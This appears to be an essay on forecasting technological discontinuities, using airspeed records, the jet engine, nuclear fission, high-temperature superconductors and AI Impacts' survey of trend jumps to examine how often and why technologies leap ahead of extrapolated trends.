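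This explanation of the jump is convincing, but Grace describes a forecast that somebody could have made, not one that somebody did. The forecaster would have had to think of plotting rockets on the same graph as airplanes and to know the rockets' speeds, which governments had good reason to keep secret. Still, this is much easier than predicting an invention, because the rockets already existed.

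### Airspeed and the jet engine

The airspeed record compares airplanes only with other airplanes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, the Fairey Delta 2's in 1956, which amounted to 19 years. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, so this aircraft beat it by about 300 miles an hour. From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 miles an hour each year. The faster rate mattered far more than the jump, since it added as much speed in a little over two years.

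The Delta 2 was a jet, but the arrival of jets in 1939 caused no discontinuity in the speed record. The first ones were not especially fast. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), the German He 178 exceeded 300 miles an hour in its first flights, and the first British jet reached 338 in 1941. The airspeed record had been 440 miles an hour in 1936. A jet-powered Gloster Meteor set a record of 606 in November 1945. Extending a straight line from 30 miles an hour in 1903 through 440 in 1936 gives about 550 for 1945, so the Meteor was only about four years ahead of the trend.

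So a forecaster in 1936 could have predicted the 1945 speed record to within 10% without knowing that anyone was working on jet engines. Many people who knew about the idea made worse forecasts.

In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards assessed jet propulsion for the Air Service. According to a NASA laboratory history (2023), his report concluded that at 250 miles an hour, about the highest speed of the day, a jet would burn five times as much fuel as an ordinary engine and propeller. He also expected the machinery to be too heavy and complex to fly, and advised against further research.

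The fuel comparison depends on speed. In an ideal jet, the share of the energy added to the air that goes into pushing the aircraft is:

efficiency = 2v / (v + w)

where v is the speed of the aircraft and w the speed of the exhaust relative to it. The British engineer Frank Whittle designed his first experimental engine for 26 pounds of air per second and 1,240 pounds of thrust at rest, which implies an exhaust speed of about 1,000 miles an hour. With that exhaust, the efficiency is 40% at 250 miles an hour and 67% at 500. Buckingham could have used the airspeed trend to judge when to repeat his calculation, because the line from 1903 to 1936 reaches 500 miles an hour in about 1941.

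Other engineers objected to the gas turbine itself, the machine that Whittle wanted to use to produce the jet. It compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas drive a turbine, which in turn drives the compressor. As Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, explained, critics thought that losses in the turbine and compressor would leave too little useful power at any temperature the metal could stand. If r is the work from a perfect turbine divided by the work that a perfect compressor would need, a real engine has power to spare only when:

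turbine efficiency × compressor efficiency > 1 / r

If r is 2, the product of the two efficiencies must exceed 0.5. The general view was that Whittle would be lucky to get a compressor efficiency of 65%. If the turbine were no better, the product would be 0.42, and the engine could not keep itself turning. Whittle assumed 80% for the compressor, and with the same figure for the turbine the product is 0.64. This is another threshold effect, in which modest improvements in two components make an unworkable engine work.

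Whittle believed that he could improve the components, and he also saw that a gas turbine was better suited to aircraft than to factories. Air is cold at high altitude, which raises r for the same maximum temperature. In the stratosphere, r rises by about a third, from 2 to about 2.65 in this example, and the required product falls to 0.38, so even two components that are each 65% efficient would do. The aircraft's forward speed also compresses some of the incoming air efficiently. And since the turbine only has to drive the compressor, the rest of the gas's expansion avoids the turbine's losses.

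The Air Ministry turned down Whittle's idea for a jet engine in 1930 because it thought the practical difficulties were too great, and most of the companies he approached agreed. They were right about the difficulties. When Whittle first ran an engine in April 1937, it sometimes accelerated out of control, and its compressor performed far below his expectations. In the United States, engineers at Pratt & Whitney and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further than the Air Ministry, telling Vladimir Pavlecka that the jet engine he had proposed would not work and would have no use even if it did.

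The US Navy asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences whether gas turbines could propel ships. Simpson and Sawyer (1950), in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, report that the committee studied the question for almost two years and recommended that the Navy build and test a gas turbine. The committee is reputed to have declared in 1940 that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft. It may have done so, but Buckingham's report and the rejections of Whittle and Pavlecka are better evidence of pessimism about jets.

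Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, wrote a 1933 article titled "Next Decade's Aero Engines Will Be Advanced But Not Radical". This was nearly right for engines in service, since British squadrons did not receive jets until July 1944. But he also mistakenly expected any radical replacement for the piston engine to appear first in cars. That had been a reasonable guess when aircraft engines came from car engines, but jets work best at high speed and altitude, conditions in which cars do not operate.

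In England in April 1941, advocates of jets told General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army's air forces, that piston engines would disappear from fighters within ten years and from all aircraft five years later. Arnold wrote that he was "enthusiastic" but "not super-enthusiastic", because in thirty years he had seen too many inventions that were going to revolutionise everything. This was a sensible use of a base rate, but he didn't rely on it alone. He had already arranged to bring Whittle's engine to America, and he thought that a gas turbine would reach 4,000 or 5,000 horsepower much more easily than a piston engine. The advocates were about right about fighters but wrong about aircraft as a whole, since many light airplanes still have piston engines.

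### Could theory have predicted the change?

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution*, the historian of technology Edward Constant used the jet engine to argue that science can reveal the need for a new paradigm while the old one still works well. He called such a case a presumptive anomaly, in which theory shows that the established technology will break down under future conditions or that an alternative will do much better.

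Propellers seem to fit this description. A propeller loses efficiency when its tips approach the speed of sound, and the tips move faster than the aircraft because they also rotate:

tip speed = √(v² + (πnD)²)

where n is the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Take a propeller ten feet across that turns 25 times a second. Its tips reach the speed of sound when the aircraft flies at about 540 miles an hour at sea level, or about 460 at 20,000 feet, where sound is slower. The airspeed trend from 1903 to 1936 reaches those speeds between 1938 and 1944. The first jet flew in 1939 and the Meteor set its record in 1945, so theory and trend together give a good estimate of when propellers would need replacing.

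The match is partly luck, since a smaller or slower propeller would have given a later date. The calculation also does not identify what will replace the propeller. But it improves on either method alone, because theory gives the speed at which propellers fail, and a forecaster can then use the trend to estimate when aircraft will reach that speed.

This kind of reasoning may not have led to the jet engine. NASA rejects Constant's account and finds little evidence that the problem of propeller tips influenced either Whittle or Hans von Ohain, who developed a jet engine independently in Germany. Both men wanted an engine that was simple and suited to flight. Designers had been adding cylinders, superchargers and cooling equipment to piston engines to get more power at greater heights. Whittle told an investor in 1935 that such engines were "exhausted" and could not become more powerful without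 becoming too complicated.

The timing supports NASA's account, because Whittle applied for his patent in January 1930, five years before the leading aerodynamicists met in Rome to discuss flight at and above the speed of sound. Von Ohain later said that the meeting should have terrified the engine manufacturers, but they ignored it. Constant's idea is still useful to forecasters, who need to know only that the limit could be calculated, regardless of what the inventors were thinking. But the manufacturers' indifference suggests that calculating a limit in advance may not change many forecasts.

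### Extending the envelope

Robert Ayres was an early advocate of extending envelope curves across paradigm changes, such as the shift from propellers to jets. The main argument for doing so is that specialists in one kind of engine can see its limits but not its successor, so they tend to predict a slowdown.

Time reported a demonstration by George Lewis, the research director of the US government's aeronautics committee, that airplanes could fly no faster than 575 miles an hour with the wing designs of the day. The magazine treated this as the point where speed records must stop rising, but Lewis's limit applied only to those designs, which could be changed. The Meteor passed it in 1945. The straight line from 1903 to 1936, if extended, passes it in 1947, so in this case crude extrapolation did better than treating a limit on current designs as a limit on flight.

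The line is much less accurate for later years. For 1976 it gives about 940 miles an hour, less than half the actual record of about 2,175 (3,500 km/h), because it doesn't account for the change of slope in the 1950s.

A forecaster in 1965 who had noticed the new slope would have made the opposite mistake. Starting from 30 miles an hour in 1903, adding 16 a year until 1955 and then 129 a year until 1965 gives a record of about 2,150. Another 11 years at 129 would have taken it above 3,500 miles an hour by 1976, but on these rough figures the record barely moved between 1965 and 1976. The new rate lasted about a decade, so it was nearly over by the time a forecaster had enough data points to trust it.

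G. Harry Stine, a science writer, produced the best-known failure of the method. In a 1961 article in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, he extended the curve of top speeds since 1820 and concluded that people would travel faster than light by 1982. Over those 141 years, top speed rose from 30 miles an hour for a galloping horse to about 17,500 for an orbiting spacecraft, or roughly 4.6% a year. At that constant rate, it would reach the speed of light only in the late twenty-second century. Reaching it by 1982 would have required growth of about 65% a year, so Stine's curve must have been steepening even on a logarithmic scale.

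That curve fitted the recent past because spacecraft had just been added to it, but it is hard to defend as a forecast. Physicists had known for half a century that nothing with mass can reach the speed of light. A forecaster using an envelope curve can ignore the limits of a particular engine, but not limits that apply to every possible engine.

### Why the speed record stopped

The airspeed record set in 1976 still stands. Astral Codex Ten gives an economic reason and a physical one. Nobody wanted to pay for the next engine, and the last technology in the series, the ramjet, reaches its limit at about the record speed. A ramjet uses the aircraft's own speed to compress the air. The essay suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the physical limit and a smart economist the economic one.

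The ramjet's limit explains why going faster required a new kind of engine, but not why nobody built one to break the record. Propellers had limits too, and engineers replaced them. There was also no general barrier to flight at 3,500 km/h. The R-7 did not qualify for the record because it was a rocket without a crew, but it had travelled at about 10,000 knots in 1957, more than five times the speed of the 1976 record.

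Physics explains more of the trend in missile speeds. AI Impacts understands that modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the early ones. An object launched horizontally at about 15,000 knots goes into orbit instead of coming down, so the R-7, an early intercontinental missile, had already reached roughly two-thirds of the maximum useful speed for a missile that coasts to its target.

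For crewed aircraft, the economic reason matters more. Every doubling of speed saves half as many hours as the one before. Over 3,000 nautical miles, going from the liner's speed to the Vimy's saves 87 hours, and going from the Constellation's to Concorde's saves about seven and a half. Going on to the speed of the SR-71, an American spy plane, saves only one more hour. Each doubling also at least doubles the power needed to hold up a given weight, unless the wings or engines become more efficient. Concorde lost money, and the United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner in the early 1970s.

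Interest in speed for its own sake had also faded. Liner companies had competed for the Blue Riband for decades, but AI Impacts notes that the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used an aircraft from 1965, and that the captain seems to have attempted it on little more than a whim.

A forecaster in 1965 could have calculated the shrinking time savings from just a distance and a list of speeds. The calculation would not have predicted the year the record stopped rising, and military demand might have prolonged the rise. But it would have been a good reason to doubt that the record could keep gaining 129 miles an hour a year, even though it showed no sign of slowing at the time.

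## Nuclear fission and warm superconductors: forecasting from physical theory

Forecasters could at least extrapolate from speed records. Past explosives gave no sign of the jump in power that came in 1945. Physicists had known for four decades that atoms held enough energy for such a jump, but until 1939 they knew no workable way to release it. In superconductivity, physicists had a successful theory, and many took it to mean that the record temperature was close to its limit, but the record quadrupled in 1986 and 1987.

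### Why the explosives trend did not contain the bomb

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion from one kilogram of it. According to Grace, the highest figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945 with the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

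The rounded figures give a similar answer. The increase from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that rate, the 11 or so further doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take about 5,600 years. A straight line through the same figures would take three million years to reach 4,500. Because these answers are so far apart, they are mainly evidence that the bomb was not on the trend in any useful sense.

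Every explosive before nuclear weapons was chemical. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, while nuclear reactions rearrange the nucleus, where much stronger forces act. *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy in various materials. The last column compares them with TNT.

| Material | Megajoules per kilogram | Multiple of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 3 | 0.7 |
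| TNT | 4.6 | 1 |
| Petrol | 44.4 | 10 |
| Hydrogen, burned | 142 | 31 |
| Tritium, radioactive decay | 583,529 | 127,000 |
| Uranium, fission | 80,620,000 | 17.5 million |

The figures for petrol and hydrogen leave out the oxygen they take from the air, which an explosive has to carry. But even an explosive with all the energy of hydrogen would be only 31 times as strong as TNT, so better chemistry could never have reached 4,500 times.

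The table also shows roughly how large a jump fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, made possible. The 1945 bomb reached less than 0.03% of the uranium figure of 17.5 million times TNT, partly because the comparison counts the weight of the whole bomb. That figure would have been far too high as a forecast of the bomb's strength, but it was a good reason to expect nuclear explosives to outclass chemical ones. A device that wasted 99.99% of the energy would still be more than 1,700 times as strong as TNT.

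### What physicists could know before 1939

*The Central Role of Energy*, an article on the chemist Frederick Soddy, dates the first estimate of the energy stored in atoms to 1903. By then Soddy and Ernest Rutherford had established that atoms store more than a million times as much energy as any source previously known on Earth. But nobody could make radioactive atoms release it faster. In 1923 a newspaper article, *The Power of the Atom*, reported that Rutherford doubted people could control atomic energy and put it to use.

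Physicists could soon have estimated the energy of fission in particular. A nucleus weighs slightly less than the separate particles that make it up, and by Einstein's E = mc² the missing mass gives the energy that binds them. By the late 1920s Francis Aston had measured enough atomic masses to show that medium-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than heavy ones, so splitting a heavy nucleus should release energy. In modern figures, the binding energy is about 7.6 million electronvolts (MeV) per particle in uranium and 8.5 in nuclei about half its size. For a uranium nucleus of 235 particles:

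energy per fission ≈ 235 × (8.5 − 7.6) ≈ 210 MeV

That comes to about 86 million megajoules per kilogram, within 7% of the figure in the table.

Like the power calculation for flight, this calculation doesn't show when the technology will arrive. Converting matter entirely into energy would release about 1,100 times as much energy as fission. Physicists have known about this energy since 1905, but nobody has found a practical way to release it from ordinary matter.

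Rutherford made his best-known remark about atomic power at a scientific meeting in September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, says he regarded hopes for atomic power as "the merest moonshine". In the version quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Nuclear Age Begins*, he was more careful, limiting the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

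Rutherford was right within those limits. The newest method was to fire protons at light elements, and the apparatus that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described at the same meeting could give each proton 0.7 MeV. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 MeV, roughly 25 times as much. Breaking even therefore required at least one proton in 25 to split a nucleus, but nearly all of them lost their energy in the target without doing so. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the scheme to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Rutherford recognized how large the energy in the nucleus was, and according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

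The *Nature* report also predicted that the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, would be a very powerful research tool. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the objection. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and the ones he pursued, such as beryllium and indium, failed.

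Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium with neutrons in 1934 without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had broken in two. A more thorough chemical analysis in Rome might have brought the discovery forward by four years, but no forecaster could have calculated whether that would happen.

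### From discovery to forecast

Whether fission could produce a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which physicists had to measure. Szilard later recalled that when he and Isidor Rabi raised the matter early in 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about ten per cent. His estimate was reasonable, since he did not yet know how many neutrons fission released. Within a few months, experimenters in Paris and New York had found about two or more per fission, enough in principle for a chain reaction.

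In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent a British government committee a memorandum on a possible "super-bomb". They predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. This was a large underestimate, as the first bombs were about 20 times as powerful. But a forecaster who extended the trend in explosives would have underestimated strength per unit weight by a factor of more than 2,000. Frisch and Peierls also warned that Germany might be developing the weapon, because "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published". Air & Space Forces Association's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) reprints part of the memorandum.

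From 1903 to 1938, a forecaster could have known roughly how large a jump was possible but had no basis for predicting when it would happen. After 1939, the timing depended mainly on engineering and money. Grace estimates that the United States spent the equivalent of roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on the bomb over a few years. She regards it as a coincidence that fission was discovered just before the largest war in history. In peacetime, developing a weapon from the same physics might have taken many more years.

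### Why success was sudden

Like the first jets, nuclear explosives might have started out no better than what they replaced. They did not, because a chain reaction has a threshold. Suppose each fission causes k further fissions on average. Then, starting from one fission:

fissions after n rounds = kⁿ

If k is 0.9, the reaction dies out after about ten fissions in total, but if k is 1.1, the 80th round has about 2,000 fissions and the number is still growing. The value of k depends on the size of the piece, because neutrons escape through the surface but cause fissions throughout the volume. A larger piece therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Newcomb applied the same geometry of squares and cubes to flying machines. Frisch and Peierls wrote that an amount above the critical size would be explosive, while a smaller one was "absolutely safe".

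This threshold effect makes the strength of nuclear explosives useless as a metric before the first success. It would have been more informative to track the supply of suitable material as it approached the critical amount, much as the range of airplanes approached the width of the Atlantic. But governments kept figures on that supply secret.

Grace argues that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and done a little weapons research every year, they would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones. A reader objected that weak ones are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which was equal to about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the metric is explosive power per unit weight, and that the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons by that measure. The objection weakens the claim that the first nuclear weapon had to produce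 an enormous explosion, but not the claim that it had to be far more powerful than TNT for its weight. AI Impacts attributes the size of that difference in power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, not to the chain reaction.

The cost per unit of explosive power had no such jump. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same explosive power from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts.

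Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is smoother on the metrics people care about most because they search hard for improvements. She finds this more plausible than another explanation, that people carry out a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so it is never far better value than the alternatives when it first appears. She points out that nobody had considered building nuclear weapons earlier and decided that they were too expensive. A few years before, even physicists did not generally think them possible. Even if progress on cost is smooth, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that explosive power would cost about the same in 1946 as in 1920 and missed the atomic bomb.

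### Superconductors and the 30 K limit

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. Researchers then found materials that worked at higher temperatures, and by 1973 the record was about 23 K.

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957. In their theory, known as BCS, vibrations in a crystal bind electrons into pairs that can flow without resistance. According to Grace, physicists understood the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K.

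The equations themselves contain no such number. In the simplest case, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts is:

T ≈ 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ measures how fast the crystal can vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction between electrons. If Θ is 300 K, a limit of 30 K amounts to assuming that λ cannot exceed about 0.41. Raising λ to 0.5 gives 46 K. The formula is reliable only for weak attraction, so these numbers are illustrative, but they show how a modest error about λ becomes a large error about temperature.

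Extrapolating the temperature record in a straight line would have given a better forecast. From 1911 to 1973 the record rose by about 0.31 K a year, and at that rate it would have passed 30 K in about 1995. It passed 30 K in 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K. They had concentrated on oxides since 1983 instead of the usual alloys.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists four discontinuities of ten years or more up to 1993:

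| Year | Material | Record (K) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | NbN | 16 | 14 |
| 1986 | LaBaCuO4 | 35 | 26 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | 93 | 140 |
| 1987 | BiCaSrCu2O9 | 105 | 10 |

The jump of 140 years can be checked against the earlier trend. The record had risen from 4.2 K to 35 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year. At that rate, another 58 K would have taken about 141 years, but it took only one. AI Impacts finds that after this discontinuity the record rose by an average of 5.7 K a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

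The 1987 material also superconducted above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is a much cheaper coolant than the liquid helium earlier superconductors needed. At the old rate, the record would have reached 77 K in about 2088.

A forecaster had about a year's warning. Grace considers the 1986 ceramic surprising mainly for theoretical reasons, because its temperature was not radically above the trend. It exceeded the supposed limit and belonged to a class of materials that few people had explored. Nobody could have calculated 93 K from those facts, but they were a good reason to take much higher temperatures seriously.

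The 30 K limit was doubtful even for conventional superconductors, the kind that BCS theory describes. In 2015 researchers reported superconductivity at about 203 K in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur under enormous pressure, and they attributed it to the conventional mechanism. Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) were still investigating how high the critical temperature of conventional superconductors could be without such pressure, in *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*

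Physics was a better guide to fission than to warm superconductors because the fission energy estimate rested on measured masses and the conservation of energy, which apply however a nucleus splits. The 30 K limit depended on one way of pairing electrons and on guesses about how strong the pairing could be. It was closer to George Lewis's limit of 575 miles an hour for the wing designs of his day than to a fundamental limit such as the speed of light.

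### Does theory before practice make for jumps?

One explanation for the bomb's sudden arrival is that the theory came first. Physicists could calculate what a bomb required before they built one, so the first was already powerful. Steam engines developed in the opposite order. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. In modern terms, Carnot showed that no engine can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work:

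maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the maximum is about 19%. By the usual estimates, Thomas Newcomen's early engines managed about 0.5%, and James Watt's reached 3 or 4% towards the end of the eighteenth century. Engineers made these gains gradually, mostly by trial and error.

But theory did not bring the first bombs close to their physical limit. Newcomen's engines reached between 2% and 3% of Carnot's maximum, while the 1945 bomb released less than 0.03% of the energy that its own weight in uranium could provide. The bomb was still a huge jump over TNT, because the limit for fission was millions of times higher and no fission bomb could work below the critical size. A very inefficient steam engine could still be useful, for instance at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap, so builders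 could sell poor engines while they worked on better ones.

Theory probably mattered more to the decision to build a bomb. An engineer can learn a lot from a bad steam engine, but uranium below the critical size does not explode at all. It's hard to imagine a government spending 1% of GDP on the project without calculations like those of Frisch and Peierls.

Superconductors fit the explanation badly. BCS theory came 46 years after the discovery of superconductivity, and the largest jump in critical temperature came about 30 years after that, in materials that the theory gave no particular reason to try.

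Evidence from other technologies is mixed. Grace notes that nuclear weapons and warm superconductors both followed major changes in basic science. But she estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 advances of similar importance, though probably far fewer that immediately created a new capability. The eight trends in her data related to basic physics were not especially jumpy, and the performance of particle accelerators, which rely on well-understood physics, rose fairly smoothly. The George Washington Bridge is a better example of theory producing a jump. Its designer relied on a then unconfirmed theory that longer decks need less stiffening because their own weight resists movement. The bridge's main span was far longer than the trend implied.

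Fission, superconductors and steam engines are too few cases to settle the question, and they are not a random sample. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, so its examples cannot show how often an early theory leads to one. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of theory. The bomb had a theory, a threshold, an enormous energy gap and a wartime budget, while the early steam engine had none of these.

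A fairer test would include technologies that had a good theory early but developed gradually, and controlled fusion may be one. In the late 1930s physicists worked out how fusion powers the stars, and since the 1950s experimenters have been improving their machines in the hope of building a power station.

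## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

Fission and high-temperature superconductors are famous partly because they jumped so far ahead of their trends, which makes them poor evidence of how often such jumps happen. To decide how far to trust a trend, a forecaster needs a base rate that also counts less spectacular technologies. AI Impacts made a large attempt to estimate one between 2015 and 2020.

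### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts gathered candidates from its investigators' own knowledge, online searches and readers, to whom it offered a bounty in 2015. It chose metrics it could find data for and compared each new data point with the trend before it. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

These trends contained 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, including 39 large ones of 100 years or more. But a messy trend can easily produce a large number of years, so Grace also judged whether each new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, and called the discontinuity robust if it did. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large.

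The Egyptian pyramids show the difference between a large discontinuity and a robust one. Over seven thousand years, the record height for structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres. At the old rate, the extra height would have taken about 43,000 years. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, was also a large discontinuity, but Grace did not count it as robust because the trend was unclear after one jump of that size.

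The 14 large, robust discontinuities came from ten events. The Djoser pyramid counts three times because it appears in three records of structure height, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count twice each.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
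| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Crossing speed | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Crossing speed for weapons | about 500 |
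| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Only about half of these events were paradigm shifts. The first telegraph cable, the airplane, the bomb, the missile and arguably the ceramic superconductor worked on different principles from what they replaced. Others were mainly existing technologies built at a much larger scale, such as the *Great Eastern*, a ship, and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it fired a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city.

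Famous technologies did not always jump ahead of their trend. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, caused none in the error rate on its benchmark.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper bound for technology in general, because it had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. The true share could be higher, since AI Impacts examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps at other times.

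The share also depends on how finely one divides a subject. Five of the twelve trends concern the height of structures or the size of ships, and they qualify because of one pyramid and one ship. If one counts areas instead of trends, nine of the 21 areas (43%) contain a large, robust discontinuity.

Much of the underlying data is unreliable, but Grace would be surprised if more careful work added or removed more than three of the ten events. She came to think large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

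### Per year or per record

A forecaster usually wants the chance of a jump over some period ahead. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year. If that rate is constant, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1%

AI Impacts also gives the rate per data point. On average, 1.4% of new points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities, so over the next ten points the chance is:

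1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 ≈ 13%

The two rates agree only if a new data point arrives about every 14 years. That is plausible for a record covering centuries, but many modern metrics improve every year. For those, the choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of 13.

Neither the yearly rate nor the rate per data point is clearly the right measure. The yearly rate is low partly because some of the histories include long stretches with little progress and poor data. When AI Impacts pools all the years instead of averaging across trends, the rate of discontinuities falls to around 0.02% a year. The rate per data point depends on record-keeping, because logging every small improvement instead of only the big ones adds many points and lowers the share that are jumps.

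The share of all progress that came from large, robust discontinuities avoids both problems. It averaged 14% across the trends, and 38% across those with at least one such discontinuity. In some trends the share was far higher. The atomic bomb, for instance, accounted for nearly all the increase in explosive power per unit weight up to 1945.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had been about the same size as the largest ships overall. The ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, a large gap that results from the different formulas.

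Suppose a ship is k times as large as the trend predicts. If the trend is exponential and grows at a rate g, then:

years ahead = ln(k) / g

For a ship five times as large to be 400 years ahead, g must be about 0.4% a year. A hyperbolic trend has the form A / (T − t), where A is a constant and T is the date at which the predicted size becomes infinite. In that case:

years ahead = (T − t) × (1 − 1/k)

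A ship of any size can be ahead of the trend by at most the number of years left until T. With ten years left, a ship five times the expected size is 8 years ahead, and one a hundred times the expected size is 9.9 years ahead. The warship trends were projected to reach infinity in the late 1860s, roughly a decade after the *Great Eastern*, so the ship's lead was close to the maximum possible on this curve.

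By many measures, Grace notes, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years, although the hyperbola implied that ships would become infinitely large in the 1860s. The hyperbola described the past better than the exponential did, but it was useless for forecasting more than a few years ahead. Grace thinks the ship was built mostly because Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who designed it, thought it was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss until its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable.

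In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured the *Great Eastern* differently, by how long it took for someone to build a longer passenger ship. Nobody did until 1899, which made the *Great Eastern* about 40 years early. This method does not require choosing a curve, but it can only be used in hindsight.

The choice of curve also affected Sempere's results for the time needed to travel around the world. Liners and trains had cut that time by 1870, a jump equal to 740 years of progress if he measured the time in days and 1,986 years if he measured its logarithm. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend on the first measure and 27.5 years ahead on the second. Sempere preferred the logarithm because the linear trend would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

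### Which trends jumped

Jumps were more common in metrics that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Grace identified 16 of these, which averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including the less robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. The three metrics closest to overall value for money had none. This fits her suggestion about nuclear weapons, that progress is smoother on whatever people care about most, but three metrics is a very small sample, and their trends were also the hardest to measure.

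Discontinuities also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. In a quick count that Grace says somebody should check, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a discontinuity. If the count holds up, a forecaster who sees one surprising jump should give some weight to faster progress afterwards, without waiting for the second surprise that AI Impacts usually requires.

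### A less selective sample

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. The list ranges from aviation and radar to condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample.

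Sempere's sample is much closer to random than AI Impacts' was, but its measurements are weaker. He relied on his own judgement instead of fitting trends, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. But he could also include jumps that nobody has good numbers for.

To compare his result with AI Impacts', Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big discontinuities would prove large and robust under thorough investigation. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. One of the AI Impacts investigators replied that their 32% was the share of strong candidates that had survived detailed investigation, while Sempere's survey was closer to estimating what share of technologies would become strong candidates. On that reading, the two figures should be multiplied, and 32% of Sempere's 24% (12 of 50) is also about 8%.

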